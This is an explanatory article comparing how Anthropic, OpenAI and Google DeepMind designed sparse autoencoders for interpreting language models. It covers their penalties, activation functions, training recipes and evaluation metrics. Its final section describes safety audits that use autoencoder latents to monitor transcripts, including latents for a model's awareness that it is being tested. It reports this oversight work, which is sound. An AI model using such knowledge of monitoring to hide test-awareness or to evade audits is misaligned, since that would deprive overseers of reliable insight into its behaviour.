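# How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind designed their sparse autoencoders, and whether the designs really differ

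## What a sparse autoencoder is and which choices its designers face

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger network as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers use SAEs mostly to study language models. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a long vector of numbers for every token. This vector, called the activation, contains whatever the model has extracted from the text up to that point, but nobody can read it directly. Researchers hope that each direction in the SAE's dictionary stands for one thing a person would recognise, such as Arabic script or a court citation.

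Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published designs. Anthropic penalised large activations, OpenAI fixed how many dictionary entries may be active at once, and DeepMind gave each entry a threshold that its activation must exceed. It is hard to tell from the designs' names whether these differences come from a disagreement about language models, habit, or little more than notation.

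### Why researchers take activations apart

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), Anthropic's first long paper on SAEs, describes why neurons are poor units for studying a network, even though they are the obvious choice. A neuron is a single coordinate of the activation vector in certain layers. In the small model studied there, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated inputs polysemantic.

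A likely cause is superposition, in which the network represents more features (properties of the text) than it has neurons and gives each feature a direction that runs across many neurons. A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. Their overlap causes little interference as long as few features occur together. This sparsity also makes it possible to recover the strength of each feature. Infinitely many combinations of thousands of feature strengths can generally produce the same 512 numbers, so recovery is feasible only if nearly all the strengths are zero.

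Bricken and colleagues first tried to train models without superposition, but gave up. A toy calculation in their paper shows why this failed. It has one neuron and four equally common features that never occur together, each of which predicts its own next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the prediction loss is (3/4) ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training on next-token prediction therefore favours a neuron that fires for two features. The remaining option was to decompose a model after training.

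Older algorithms for this job, known as dictionary learning, search for the best combination of directions separately for every input. Bricken and colleagues chose the cruder SAE for two reasons. It can handle billions of examples, and its encoder resembles a layer of the language model, so it should not find features that the model itself cannot access. The second reason is an argument rather than a finding, and the DeepMind paper *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) treats it as an open question.

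SAEs can find features that are hard to see in individual neurons. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the data Bricken and colleagues used, but 81% of the tokens on which one of their dictionary entries is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No single neuron in the model corresponds to this entry. They chose the example because it is easy to check, so it shows what an SAE can find but is weak evidence about the typical entry.

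### The network and its 2023 form

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation $x$ into a long list $f$ of mostly zero numbers, and a decoder, which turns the list back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$f(x) = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each entry of $f$ is a latent, and $f$ normally has many more entries than $x$. The encoder multiplies row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$, which acts as a detector for latent $i$, by the centred input and adds a bias to get the latent's pre-activation. The activation function $\sigma$ then determines whether the latent is on and how strongly. Column $i$ of the decoder matrix, $d_i$, is the latent's decoder direction, which the SAE adds to the reconstruction in proportion to $f_i$. Some versions do not subtract $b_{\text{dec}}$ in the encoder, but they can compute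 the same functions because $b_{\text{enc}}$ can absorb the change.

*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) still gives the same encoder and decoder and leaves the choice of activation function open.

Two groups filled in the skeleton in nearly the same way in the autumn of 2023. One was the Anthropic team. The other was Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, a group outside the large labs. Both used the ReLU activation function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, and both minimised the same kind of loss:

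$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' activation sizes, weighted by the coefficient $\lambda$.

The two studies differed in scale and in which part of the model they examined. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activations from the 512 neurons of a one-layer model, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output, in models of 70 million and 410 million parameters. They used 5 to 50 million activations, and a run took under an hour on one graphics processor.

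The groups' architectures differed on one point, whether the encoder and decoder shared a weight matrix. Cunningham and colleagues used one matrix for both because they expected the direction that detects a feature and the direction that represents it to be nearly the same, and sharing halves the memory. Bricken and colleagues used two because they saw that the encoder directions of similar latents pointed away from each other, which helps avoid false activations. Neel Nanda independently replicated their work and found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder directions, where 1 would mean identical. When Cunningham and colleagues moved from the residual stream to neurons, they also kept more latents alive by using separate matrices.

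All three labs started from the untied version's equations, including the shared bias. OpenAI's main paper on the subject, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), takes its baseline from Bricken and colleagues, as does DeepMind's Gated paper.

### What the standard measurements measure

L0 is the number of latents active on a token, and papers usually report its average. Researchers want to keep L0 low, but ordinary gradient training cannot lower it directly. If an activation falls from 4.0 to 3.9, the count stays the same, so the gradient is zero. The L1 penalty falls smoothly as activations shrink, so the 2023 designs use it as a stand-in.

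The raw reconstruction error depends on the scale of the activations. Gao and colleagues divide it by the error of always guessing the average activation. The result, called the fraction of variance unexplained, is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 if the autoencoder does no better than that guess.

Fewer active latents mean a worse copy. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) give figures for SAEs with 131,072 latents at three penalty strengths:

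| Activations from | $\lambda$ | L0 | Normalised error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, neurons | 2 | 99.6 | 0.031 | 98.3% |
| One-layer model, neurons | 5 | 38.7 | 0.066 | 96.4% |
| One-layer model, neurons | 10 | 20.1 | 0.131 | 91.4% |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 2 | 81.6 | 0.095 | 95.7% |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 5 | 33.2 | 0.163 | 90.4% |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 10 | 8.7 | 0.255 | 83.9% |

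In the one-layer model, cutting the number of active latents fivefold roughly quadruples the error. A fair comparison of two designs therefore requires a curve of error against L0 for each, or at least one point from each at the same L0.

Loss recovered, the last column, concerns the language model's predictions. Researchers replace the real activation with the SAE's reconstruction, let the model run on, and measure its average prediction loss, $CE_{\text{SAE}}$. They compare this with the loss of the untouched model and with the loss when zeros replace the activation:

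$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{CE_{\text{SAE}} - CE_{\text{original}}}{CE_{\text{zero}} - CE_{\text{original}}}$$

The score depends heavily on how much the zeros raise the loss. Rajamanoharan and colleagues list the losses for layer 20 of Gemma-7B, a Google model. The untouched model has a loss of 2.54. Replacing the residual stream with zeros raises it to 19.59, while replacing that layer's neuron output with zeros raises it only to 2.69. An SAE that adds 0.1 to the loss in either place would thus score 99.4% on the residual stream but 31% on the neuron output.

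A high score can also hide a large drop in performance. OpenAI's largest SAE, with 16 million latents, recovers 98.2% of the loss in GPT-4, but Gao and colleagues calculate that GPT-4 with this SAE spliced in predicts text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. Cunningham and colleagues report an unnormalised measure. One of their reconstructions raised the small model's perplexity, the exponential of its loss, from 25 to 40.

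A dead latent no longer activates on any input, so it wastes its place in the dictionary. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died when they took no steps to prevent it. Papers differ on how long a latent must be inactive to count as dead. Bricken and colleagues used 12,500 training steps, or about 100 million activations at their batch size, whereas Anthropic's 2024 recipe and Gao and colleagues use 10 million. A latent that fires once in 50 million tokens would usually count as alive under the older cut-off and dead under the newer one. Latents that still fire can also be hard to interpret. Bricken and colleagues found a cluster of latents that fire about once in 10 million tokens, and almost none of them made sense to a human reader.

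None of these numbers measures how well an SAE explains a model's activations or how useful it is in practice. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly by keeping a separate entry for each, but would explain nothing. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested more than 200 SAEs and found that gains in sparsity and reconstruction do not reliably improve performance on practical tasks.

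### Two faults of the L1 penalty

The L1 penalty makes latents too weak. Take a latent whose true value on some token is 5, with a decoder direction of length one and $\lambda = 2$. If the encoder outputs $f$, the loss is

$$(5 - f)^2 + 2f$$

At $f = 5$ the copy is perfect and the loss is 10. At $f = 4$ the error adds 1 and the penalty adds 8, so the loss is 9. This is the minimum, because the derivative, $-2(5 - f) + 2$, is zero only at $f = 4$. Training therefore settles on a value that is 20% too small.

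This effect, called shrinkage, subtracts a constant amount, so weak features lose the largest share of their value. With $\lambda = 2$, a true value of 50 becomes 49 and a true value of 1 becomes 0. Wright and Sharkey (2024) derived the effect for SAEs in this one-latent form in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*. Statisticians have known about it since the 1990s from the lasso, a regression method with the same penalty.

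A penalty on the number of active latents would also remove weak features, but it would leave the others at full size. If switching the latent on added 2 to the loss, whatever the latent's size, then the loss would be 2 at $f = 5$ and 25 at $f = 0$, so the latent would stay at 5. A feature of strength 1 would still vanish, because leaving it out would add only 1 to the loss.

Shrinkage follows from the algebra, but how much it matters in real SAEs is less certain. Wright and Sharkey trained SAEs on all six layers of Pythia-70M, a small open model, and found reconstructions with less than 90% of the original length in every layer but the last. Some of that gap would exist without shrinkage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues show in the Gated paper that any imperfect reconstruction is shorter than the original on average, even when its scale is unbiased. To correct for shrinkage, Wright and Sharkey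 froze each SAE and learned one multiplier per latent. This recovered about 16% of the lost prediction quality, and retraining the decoder directions as well raised that to 24%, so most of the loss in their SAEs had some other source.

The second fault is that training could push the L1 penalty towards zero without making anything sparser. Suppose the latent with activation 4 has a decoder direction of length 1. Dividing the activation by 10 and multiplying the decoder direction by 10 leaves the latent's contribution at 0.4 × 10 = 4. The reconstruction and the number of active latents stay the same, but the L1 penalty falls from 8 to 0.8. ReLU allows this rescaling by any factor, since scaling down a latent's detector and bias scales down its output by the same amount.

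Designers have closed the loophole in two ways. Both 2023 papers fix the length of every decoder direction at one. Anthropic's 2024 recipe lets the lengths vary but includes them in the penalty, which becomes $\lambda \sum_i f_i \|d_i\|_2$. In the example, the penalty is 2 × 0.4 × 10, or 8 again, so the trick no longer lowers it.

### Five choices

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024), DeepMind's paper on the JumpReLU design, describes most SAEs in terms of an activation function and a loss that combines reconstruction error, a sparsity term and optional extras. Adding the decoder's scale and the control of L0 gives five points on which designs can differ.

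| Choice | Bricken and colleagues | Cunningham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function | ReLU | ReLU |
| Sparsity term | L1 | L1 |
| Decoder scale | Length fixed at one | Length fixed at one |
| Prevention of dead latents | Periodic resampling | Untied weights, for neurons only |
| Control of the sparsity level | Tune $\lambda$ | Tune $\lambda$ |

The activation function matters because latents are noisy detectors of features. *Jumping Ahead* describes a latent whose pre-activation is high when its feature is present, and low but sometimes still positive when it is absent. ReLU lets the small false positives through. Lowering the bias removes them but weakens every true detection by the same amount. A rule that blocks small values and passes large ones unchanged avoids this weakening, and the later designs from OpenAI and DeepMind all use a rule of this kind.

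In 2023, Anthropic addressed dead latents with resampling, which reinitializes each dead latent using an input that the SAE currently reconstructs badly. Resampling helped, but it also caused sudden jumps in the loss.

How designers control the sparsity level affects how far anyone can trust a comparison between autoencoders. $\lambda$ sets L0 only indirectly. Anthropic describes cases in which training twice as long with half as many latents changed the reconstruction error and the L1 penalty by less than 1%, while L0 fell by 30%. $\lambda$ also has no natural value. When Cunningham and colleagues varied the penalty, sparsity and accuracy traded off smoothly, without a kink that would mark one level as correct.

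The five choices are not independent. OpenAI's TopK rule keeps only the $k$ largest pre-activations on each token. That one choice lets the designers set L0 directly and drop the sparsity term, so exploiting the loophole no longer lowers the loss. Counting the rows on which two designs differ would therefore overstate how different they are.

### Three explanations and what each predicts

If the labs really disagree, their designs should rest on different assumptions about features. A lab that fixes the number of active latents per token might believe that every token contains about the same number of features, while a lab that learns thresholds might believe that features vary in how clearly they stand out. The designs should then produce different dictionaries from the same activations. Dictionaries can also differ for other reasons, so any such test needs a baseline. Bricken and colleagues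 applied one design to two language models that differed only in their random starting point. They found the Arabic latent in both, with activations that correlated at 0.91. That latent was hand-picked, but the result gives some idea of how much variation to expect when the design stays the same.

Path dependence means that a choice persists because someone made it early and it is hard to change. Trained dictionaries, software and published baselines all make changing it harder. If path dependence explains the designs, labs should keep some choices after the reasons for them are gone. One possible example is a decoder with its lengths fixed at one in an SAE that has no L1 penalty, since the loophole this closes offers no advantage without that penalty. Another possible example is a component that a lab keeps after its own tests have shown an alternative to be as good.

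If the designs have converged, it should be possible to turn one into another with algebra, and labs should be using each other's techniques. There is some evidence that labs do use each other's techniques. Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues say in a January 2025 Anthropic note that their training setup uses techniques from DeepMind's work.

The two repairs of the scaling loophole are a small example of the first. After training, Anthropic rescales each decoder direction to length one and multiplies the latent's encoder weights and bias by the old length, which leaves both the outputs and the penalty unchanged. In theory, then, the fixed and free decoders are the same design. Yet Anthropic's team believed that freeing the lengths, together with the new penalty, was the most important change they had made since 2023, though they had not tested every change separately. Training can reach different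 solutions in two designs even if both can express the same ones, so experiments would still be needed after a proof of equivalence.

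## Anthropic: penalties on the size of activations

Anthropic published three full recipes for training SAEs, in October 2023, April 2024 and January 2025. Each controls sparsity by adding a penalty for active latents to the loss. In the first recipe, the penalty grows in proportion to a latent's activation. In the last, the penalty is almost the same for every latent that is clearly active, regardless of how strongly it activates, so the usual description of Anthropic's SAEs as L1 designs fits only the earlier recipes.

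### The 2023 recipe

Bricken and colleagues ran their one-layer model on 40 million passages of text and collected the activations of 250 tokens from each, 10 billion in all. They shuffled these and trained each SAE for a million steps, using 8,192 activations per step without reusing any. More data made the features look sharper to the researchers who inspected them.

The loss was the squared error plus an L1 penalty, with every decoder direction held at length one. To keep the lengths fixed, the team removed the part of each gradient that pointed along the decoder direction before passing it to Adam, the algorithm that turned gradients into weight changes. They did this instead of letting each training step change the lengths and then resetting them, because Adam keeps running averages of past gradients, and these would have continued to include changes in length that the reset had already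 undone. Removing that part of the gradient lowered the loss slightly.

The encoder first subtracts the decoder's bias from the input. The team adopted this step after working on toy problems, where the SAE gave the results they expected only when it had a learned bias at both its input and its output. They initialized this bias to the geometric median of the data, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data points.

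For dead latents, they used the following resampling procedure:

1. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find every latent that has not fired in the last 12,500 steps.
2. Compute the SAE's loss on 819,200 random inputs.
3. For each dead latent, draw one of these inputs, with a probability proportional to the square of its loss. An input with three times the loss is nine times as likely to come up.
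4. Point the latent's decoder direction at that input. Point its encoder weights the same way, at a fifth of the average length among living latents, and set its bias to zero.
5. Clear Adam's running averages for the weights that changed.

The short encoder vector makes the new latent fire only weakly at first, so it barely affects the others. Resampling worked better than leaving dead latents alone or restarting them at random, but doing it too often made training diverge. The last round came a tenth of the way through training, so latents that died later were not resampled.

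Bricken and colleagues supported these choices with intuition and anecdotal evidence rather than systematic tests, because they had added them at different times and the choices affected one another. They also had no single number to optimise. They had hoped to find the best SAE by minimising the total information needed to describe the dictionary and the data, but this measure could favour SAEs with hundreds of active latents per token. Instead, they read the features, plotted how often each latent fired, measured reconstruction error and ran tests on toy models. Their judgement of individual features therefore strongly influenced which designs they kept, as it did a few months later when they tried to replace L1.

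### A flatter penalty, tried and dropped

By February 2024 Anthropic's team suspected that shrinkage was one reason their SAEs recovered less of the language model's loss than they had hoped. They tried a penalty that stops growing when a latent is strongly active:

$$\sum_i \frac{A}{B}\tanh(B f_i)$$

The function tanh rises from zero with an initial slope of one and levels off at one. For a weak activation, the penalty is therefore close to $A f_i$, the same as an L1 penalty with coefficient $A$. For a strong activation, the penalty stays near $A/B$, so making the activation slightly smaller barely reduces it.

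In the one-latent example from the previous section, an L1 penalty with $\lambda = 2$ shrank a latent from its true value of 5 to 4. The tanh penalty with $A = 2$ and $B = 1$ shrinks it only to 4.9998. Both penalties reduce a latent with a true value of 1 to 0.

The new SAEs had a better trade-off between L0 and loss recovered, often by a wide margin, but their features were much harder to interpret. The team traced this to high-frequency latents, which were much more numerous than under L1. Some fired on more than 10% of tokens. Changing $A$ and $B$ over a wide range did not help, and neither did several small changes to the architecture.

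The team considered whether L1 works partly because it penalises strong activations. Some arithmetic makes this plausible. For a latent that fires at strength 5 on a tenth of all tokens, an L1 penalty with $\lambda = 2$ adds an average of 1.0 per token to the loss, while the tanh penalty above adds only 0.2. Tanh therefore penalises common, strong latents much less. But if this weaker penalty were the whole explanation, a large enough $A$ should have removed these latents, and the team did not see that happen. They set tanh aside without an explanation.

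In early 2024, a tanh penalty did better than L1 on L0 and loss recovered, but Anthropic's team kept L1 because they disliked the features that tanh produced. Habit is therefore unlikely to explain the choice. The evidence is thin, though, since they published neither interpretability scores nor frequency counts for the two kinds of SAE.

The L1 penalty also caused problems, including the cluster of latents in the 2023 dictionaries that almost never fired. Neel Nanda had found in his replication that their encoder directions were nearly identical, while their decoder directions looked random. According to the February update, the L1 penalty suppressed these latents before they learned to represent anything useful. Training lowers such a latent's pre-activation in every available way, and subtracting the bias had added another way to do so. Some of the language model's neurons are almost always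 close to zero, so subtracting the bias gives the encoder a nearly constant input from each of them. Weights on these inputs act as an extra negative bias. All the failed latents used the same neurons for this, which is why their encoder directions were so similar.

At the time, the team's main hope for reviving dead latents was ghost grads, an extra loss that gives those latents a training signal. It helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference on larger ones. The team also found a bug that caused every latent to be treated as dead at the start of training, but fixing it made the results worse.

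### Decoder lengths set free

The April 2024 recipe from Anthropic went back to ReLU and a penalty proportional to size. It dropped the fixed decoder lengths and the bias subtraction:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \|d_i\|_2$$

The product $f_i\|d_i\|_2$ is the length of the vector that latent $i$ adds to the reconstruction, so rescaling still cannot lower the penalty. The team considered this change the most important but did not explain why it helped. One possible reason is that letting the decoder vectors have any length makes the special handling of Adam's gradients unnecessary.

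The team scaled each dataset so that the average activation vector had length $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is its number of entries. This makes $\lambda$ comparable across language models of different widths, and 5 was a reasonable default. The penalty rose from zero to full strength over the first 5% of training. A typical run took 200,000 steps with up to 4,096 activations each, about a tenth of the data Bricken and colleagues had used. Fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end, so they used neither resampling nor ghost grads.

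Their results for the neurons of a four-layer model show how the sum of activations, which the penalty controls, relates to the number of active latents:

| $\lambda$ | L0 | Sum of activations | Normalised error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 264.0 | 95.0 | 0.068 | 96.8% |
| 5 | 69.9 | 56.9 | 0.125 | 92.9% |
| 10 | 26.5 | 39.4 | 0.185 | 88.4% |

Raising the penalty from its weakest setting ($\lambda = 2$) to its strongest ($\lambda = 10$) reduces the number of active latents by 90% but their summed activation by only 59%. The average strength per active latent (the third column divided by the second) therefore rises from 0.36 to 1.49. The stronger penalty mostly eliminates weak latents, so L1 is a loose proxy for L0.

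The team's method of choosing between recipes probably favoured L1. They generally wanted a change if it consistently lowered the training loss by at least 1%, or if it left the loss about equal and made the recipe simpler. This rule works for comparing learning rates or starting values, but not penalties, because the penalty is part of the loss. The team warned that even losses with different L1 coefficients are not comparable. (The April change was an exception, since the old and new penalties agree when every decoder direction has length one.) The team could therefore judge a refinement of the L1 recipe by its loss alone, but needed other evidence to judge a replacement for L1. This may have made them more likely to keep L1 because they had started with it, although nobody on the team has said so. They did acknowledge that they were aiming for a lower loss and had not dealt with the fact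 that the loss was not what they ultimately cared about.

The same update contains a proposal that would have changed what the penalty measures. L1 and tanh depend only on how strongly a latent fires. Chris Olah and three colleagues suggested also counting how much it affects the language model's prediction. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the language model's loss with respect to latent $i$, then $f_i g_i$ estimates that effect. With $g_x$ as the gradient with respect to the activation itself, their loss was

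$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i + \alpha \sum_i |f_i g_i| + \beta\,|(x - \hat{x}) \cdot g_x|$$

The third term encourages few latents to be influential, and the fourth penalizes influence that the reconstruction misses. Anthropic's reasoning was that a feature both represents the input and acts on the output, and that both roles should be sparse. In a brief trial on a one-layer model, the features looked about as good as ordinary ones. These penalties follow more directly from a view about what features are than any others Anthropic considered in these years, but the January 2025 recipe does not include them.

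### Scaling up to Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the April recipe to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. They trained their autoencoders on the residual stream at the middle layer because it is narrower than the neuron layers, so training takes less compute, and because they expected to find abstract features halfway through the model.

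They trained three dictionaries, all with an L1 coefficient of 5:

| Latents | Dead at the end of training | Still alive, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and each SAE explained at least 65% of the variance. The April recipe had kept dead latents below 1% on small models, but here the third dictionary was eight times as large as the second and had only about 4.3 times as many living latents. The recipe had no step for reviving dead latents, and Templeton and colleagues expected that better training could reduce their number.

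Training an SAE with 34 million latents takes too much compute to repeat with different settings, so the team used scaling laws, which are trends fitted to many small runs and extended to large ones. The compute needed to train an SAE is proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps. For each amount of compute, the team looked for the combination of latents and steps with the lowest loss. This lowest loss fell roughly as a power law, so each doubling of compute cut it by about the same percentage. The best numbers of latents and steps also followed power laws, with latents growing somewhat faster. The best learning rate shrank as compute increased. The team used these trends to choose the number of steps for the largest run.

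The method needs one quantity to minimise, and the team used the training loss at an L1 coefficient of 5. They had found that SAEs with a low loss tended to have interpretable features and to do better on L0 and dead latents, though they had little confidence that this loss was the best proxy. Scaling laws fitted to it would not carry over to a different penalty, which gave the team another practical reason to stay with L1.

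The L1 dictionaries contained features that people could recognise. One latent in the largest dictionary responds most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and more weakly to similar bridges and other monuments. It also responds to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE's training data contained only text. Templeton and colleagues picked this latent and three others for their simple meanings, and had Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, grade about 1,000 activations of each. The strong activations fitted the proposed meanings closely. The May 2026 version of *Scaling Monosemanticity* also lists among its main findings that the rarer a concept is, the larger the dictionary has to be before some latent represents it. Dead latents in a large dictionary are therefore a problem, because they take up space that could represent rare concepts.

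### The January 2025 recipe

Eight months later Anthropic replaced both the activation function and the penalty. In between, the team had tested OpenAI's and DeepMind's designs. The new recipe uses JumpReLU, the thresholded activation that DeepMind had introduced for SAEs in 2024. If $z_i$ is a latent's pre-activation, then

$$f_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > e^{t_i} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

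The SAE learns $t_i$, the logarithm of the threshold, so the threshold itself can never become negative. The loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda_S \sum_i \tanh\big(c f_i \|d_i\|_2\big) + \lambda_P \sum_i \text{ReLU}\big(e^{t_i} - f_i\big)\|d_i\|_2$$

The middle term is the tanh penalty from February 2024, now applied to the latent's contribution $f_i\|d_i\|_2$. The team set $c = 4$, which makes it level off quickly:

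| Size of contribution | $\tanh(4 \times \text{size})$ | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 3.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.76 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 1.000 | practically 0 |

A latent that contributes 5 gets almost exactly the same penalty as one that contributes 1, so the total penalty comes close to counting active latents. The threshold brings it closer still. At the recipe's starting values, thresholds are about 1.1 and decoder directions are about 0.58 long, so a latent that barely switches on contributes about 0.64, where tanh is already at 99% of its maximum. At the start, almost no active latents fall in the range below that, where the penalty is only partial.

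The weight $\lambda_S$ is then roughly the penalty for each active latent. The team gives two values for it in the same note, "around 10" and 20 as a reasonable default, without explaining the difference. For a language model with 4,096 entries per activation, the recipe's scaling makes the squared length of a typical activation about 4,096. To be worth switching on, a latent must therefore reduce the squared error by about 0.5% of that squared length if $\lambda_S$ is 20, or about 0.25% if it is 10. Anyone who copies the recipe could end up with quite different L0s depending on which value they use.

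The last term, which the team calls the pre-act loss, applies to inactive latents. Its weight $\lambda_P$ is only 0.000003 because nearly all latents are inactive on any one token. If a million inactive latents each have a threshold times decoder length of 1, the term adds 3 to the loss, while 100 active latents, each penalized by 20, add 2,000. The team found the term extremely helpful against dead latents.

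How the term helps depends on which variable it contains. The printed formula uses $f_i$, which is zero for a silent latent, so the penalty is the threshold times the decoder length. Training can then reduce the penalty by lowering the threshold until the latent fires again. Judging by the term's name, the team may have meant the pre-activation $z_i$. In that case the term would also pull the pre-activation up towards the threshold, even on tokens where it is far below, which would revive a latent much more directly.

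Thresholds need a special training signal because a tiny change in a threshold usually has no effect and occasionally switches a latent on or off. Anthropic, like DeepMind, uses a straight-through estimator, a substitute gradient that acts only when the pre-activation is close to the threshold (within 1, in Anthropic's case). DeepMind used this gradient only for the thresholds, whereas Anthropic lets it flow to all parameters. The derivatives in Anthropic's note show a substitute only for the threshold, so anyone reproducing the method has to work out how the gradient reaches the encoder.

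The other settings changed as well. In the table, $n$ is the number of entries in an activation and $m$ the number of latents:

| | April 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function | ReLU | JumpReLU |
| Usual penalty weight | 5 | "around 10", or 20 |
| Penalty at full strength | After 5% of training | At the end of training |
| Usual learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.0002 |
| Activations per step | 2,048 or 4,096 | 32,768 |
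| Starting encoder weights | Copy of the decoder's | Copy of the decoder's, times $n/m$ |
| Starting encoder bias | Zero | Set so that about 10,000 latents fire per token |
| Measure against dead latents | None | Pre-act loss and starting bias |

With the new starting bias, about 10,000 latents are active per token when training begins, and the number falls as the penalty rises. The team believes this matters for avoiding dead latents, and the starting values suggest why. With $n = 4{,}096$ and a million latents, the encoder weights start at about 0.4% of the decoder's, so nearly every pre-activation starts very close to its threshold. That is well inside the range where the substitute gradient acts, so the gradient can adjust almost every latent at the start.

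As in the older recipe, the decoder lengths are free and appear in the penalty, and the team rescales them to one after training. Under JumpReLU, this rescaling must also multiply each threshold by the old decoder length, or the latent will switch on for different inputs than before. The printed conversion omits the thresholds, and its four equations match those in the April 2024 recipe, which had no thresholds. This is probably a mistake in the write-up rather than in the code, but it is a small sign that the team worked by adding parts to an existing recipe. The team also says it had not extensively tested the individual choices, which it used for crosscoders (SAEs that span several layers) as well.

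### Why tanh might have worked the second time

In the January 2025 note, the team does not mention the failed trial or say why tanh had become acceptable, so any explanation here is an inference.

Moving the decoder length inside the penalty is the least likely reason. In the 2023 design every decoder direction had length one, so $f_i$ and $f_i\|d_i\|_2$ were equal. If the February 2024 trial kept that constraint, the two tanh penalties have the same minimum. Letting the lengths vary could still have changed the path training took, as it apparently did for L1.

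The threshold is a better candidate because it deals with a side effect of removing shrinkage. Under L1, every strong activation pushes the latent's bias down a little, and a lower bias also stops the latent from firing weakly on tokens where it shouldn't. The tanh penalty removes that push, so a ReLU latent can keep a high bias and fire weakly on a large share of tokens, which would make it a high-frequency latent. JumpReLU can cut off the weak activations without changing the strong ones. However, a heavier tanh penalty should also have suppressed weak activations in 2024, and the team reported that increasing it did not solve the problem. The threshold would also not help with latents that fire strongly on many tokens.

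The slower schedule may have contributed. The January 2025 recipe raised the penalty over all of training instead of the first 5%, and it controlled how often latents fired at the start. With a million latents and 10,000 active per token, each latent initially fires on about 1% of tokens, far below the 10% that caused trouble before, but nothing in the recipe keeps it at that rate.

The high-frequency latents may also have remained, and the team may have become less concerned about them. In February 2024 the team judged interpretability without publishing a measurement. By August, Anthropic had described ways to evaluate how interpretable dictionary features are, which could have shown that a few such latents do little harm in a large dictionary. The January note has no frequency counts that would settle this. Training an autoencoder with the new recipe but with ReLU in place of JumpReLU,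 then counting the latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, would isolate the effect of the threshold.

Of these changes, the threshold seems most likely to be the main cause, since only it acts directly on weak, frequent firing. The team dropped the L1 penalty that had defined its design as soon as it had a usable version of the alternative, and it gave no argument about the nature of features for using L1 or for dropping it. If the team had chosen L1 because it believed a feature's strength should be penalized, it would have needed to explain the switch to a penalty that roughly counts active features.

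### SAEs in safety audits

By 2026 Anthropic was using SAEs to investigate its own models' behaviour. Researchers find a transcript in which a model does something worrying, look up which latents were active, and study those that seem to matter, such as latents for distress or for the model's awareness that it is being tested. They can then use these latents to monitor other transcripts.

The number of active latents is a practical problem in this work, because even a short transcript can produce thousands of latent activations, many of them about syntax or exact wording. For the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, the safety report on that model, the team used contrastive prompts to isolate groups of relevant latents. Anthropic's June 2026 update describes another approach, the turn-averaged SAE, from researchers in the company's fellowship programme. They average the residual stream over all tokens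 in one turn of a conversation and train an SAE on the averages. With an L0 of 100, a 500-token turn yields 50,000 activations with the ordinary method and 100 with the new one.

The researchers trained both kinds of SAE on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, using a public collection of chatbot conversations. In one example, the model gives 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, when the right answer is 88. The strongest latents of the ordinary SAE concern arithmetic, digits and number systems, while the top latent of the turn-averaged SAE concerns wrong answers to number puzzles.

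They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare the two on a larger set of turns. Using only the active features, it picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones, which often contain specific words from the text. Asked which set described the turn more completely, it chose the turn-averaged features 77% of the time. The new method thus loses detail but, in one language model's judgment, gives a better summary. It works by changing the SAE's input, which can be done with any activation function or penalty.

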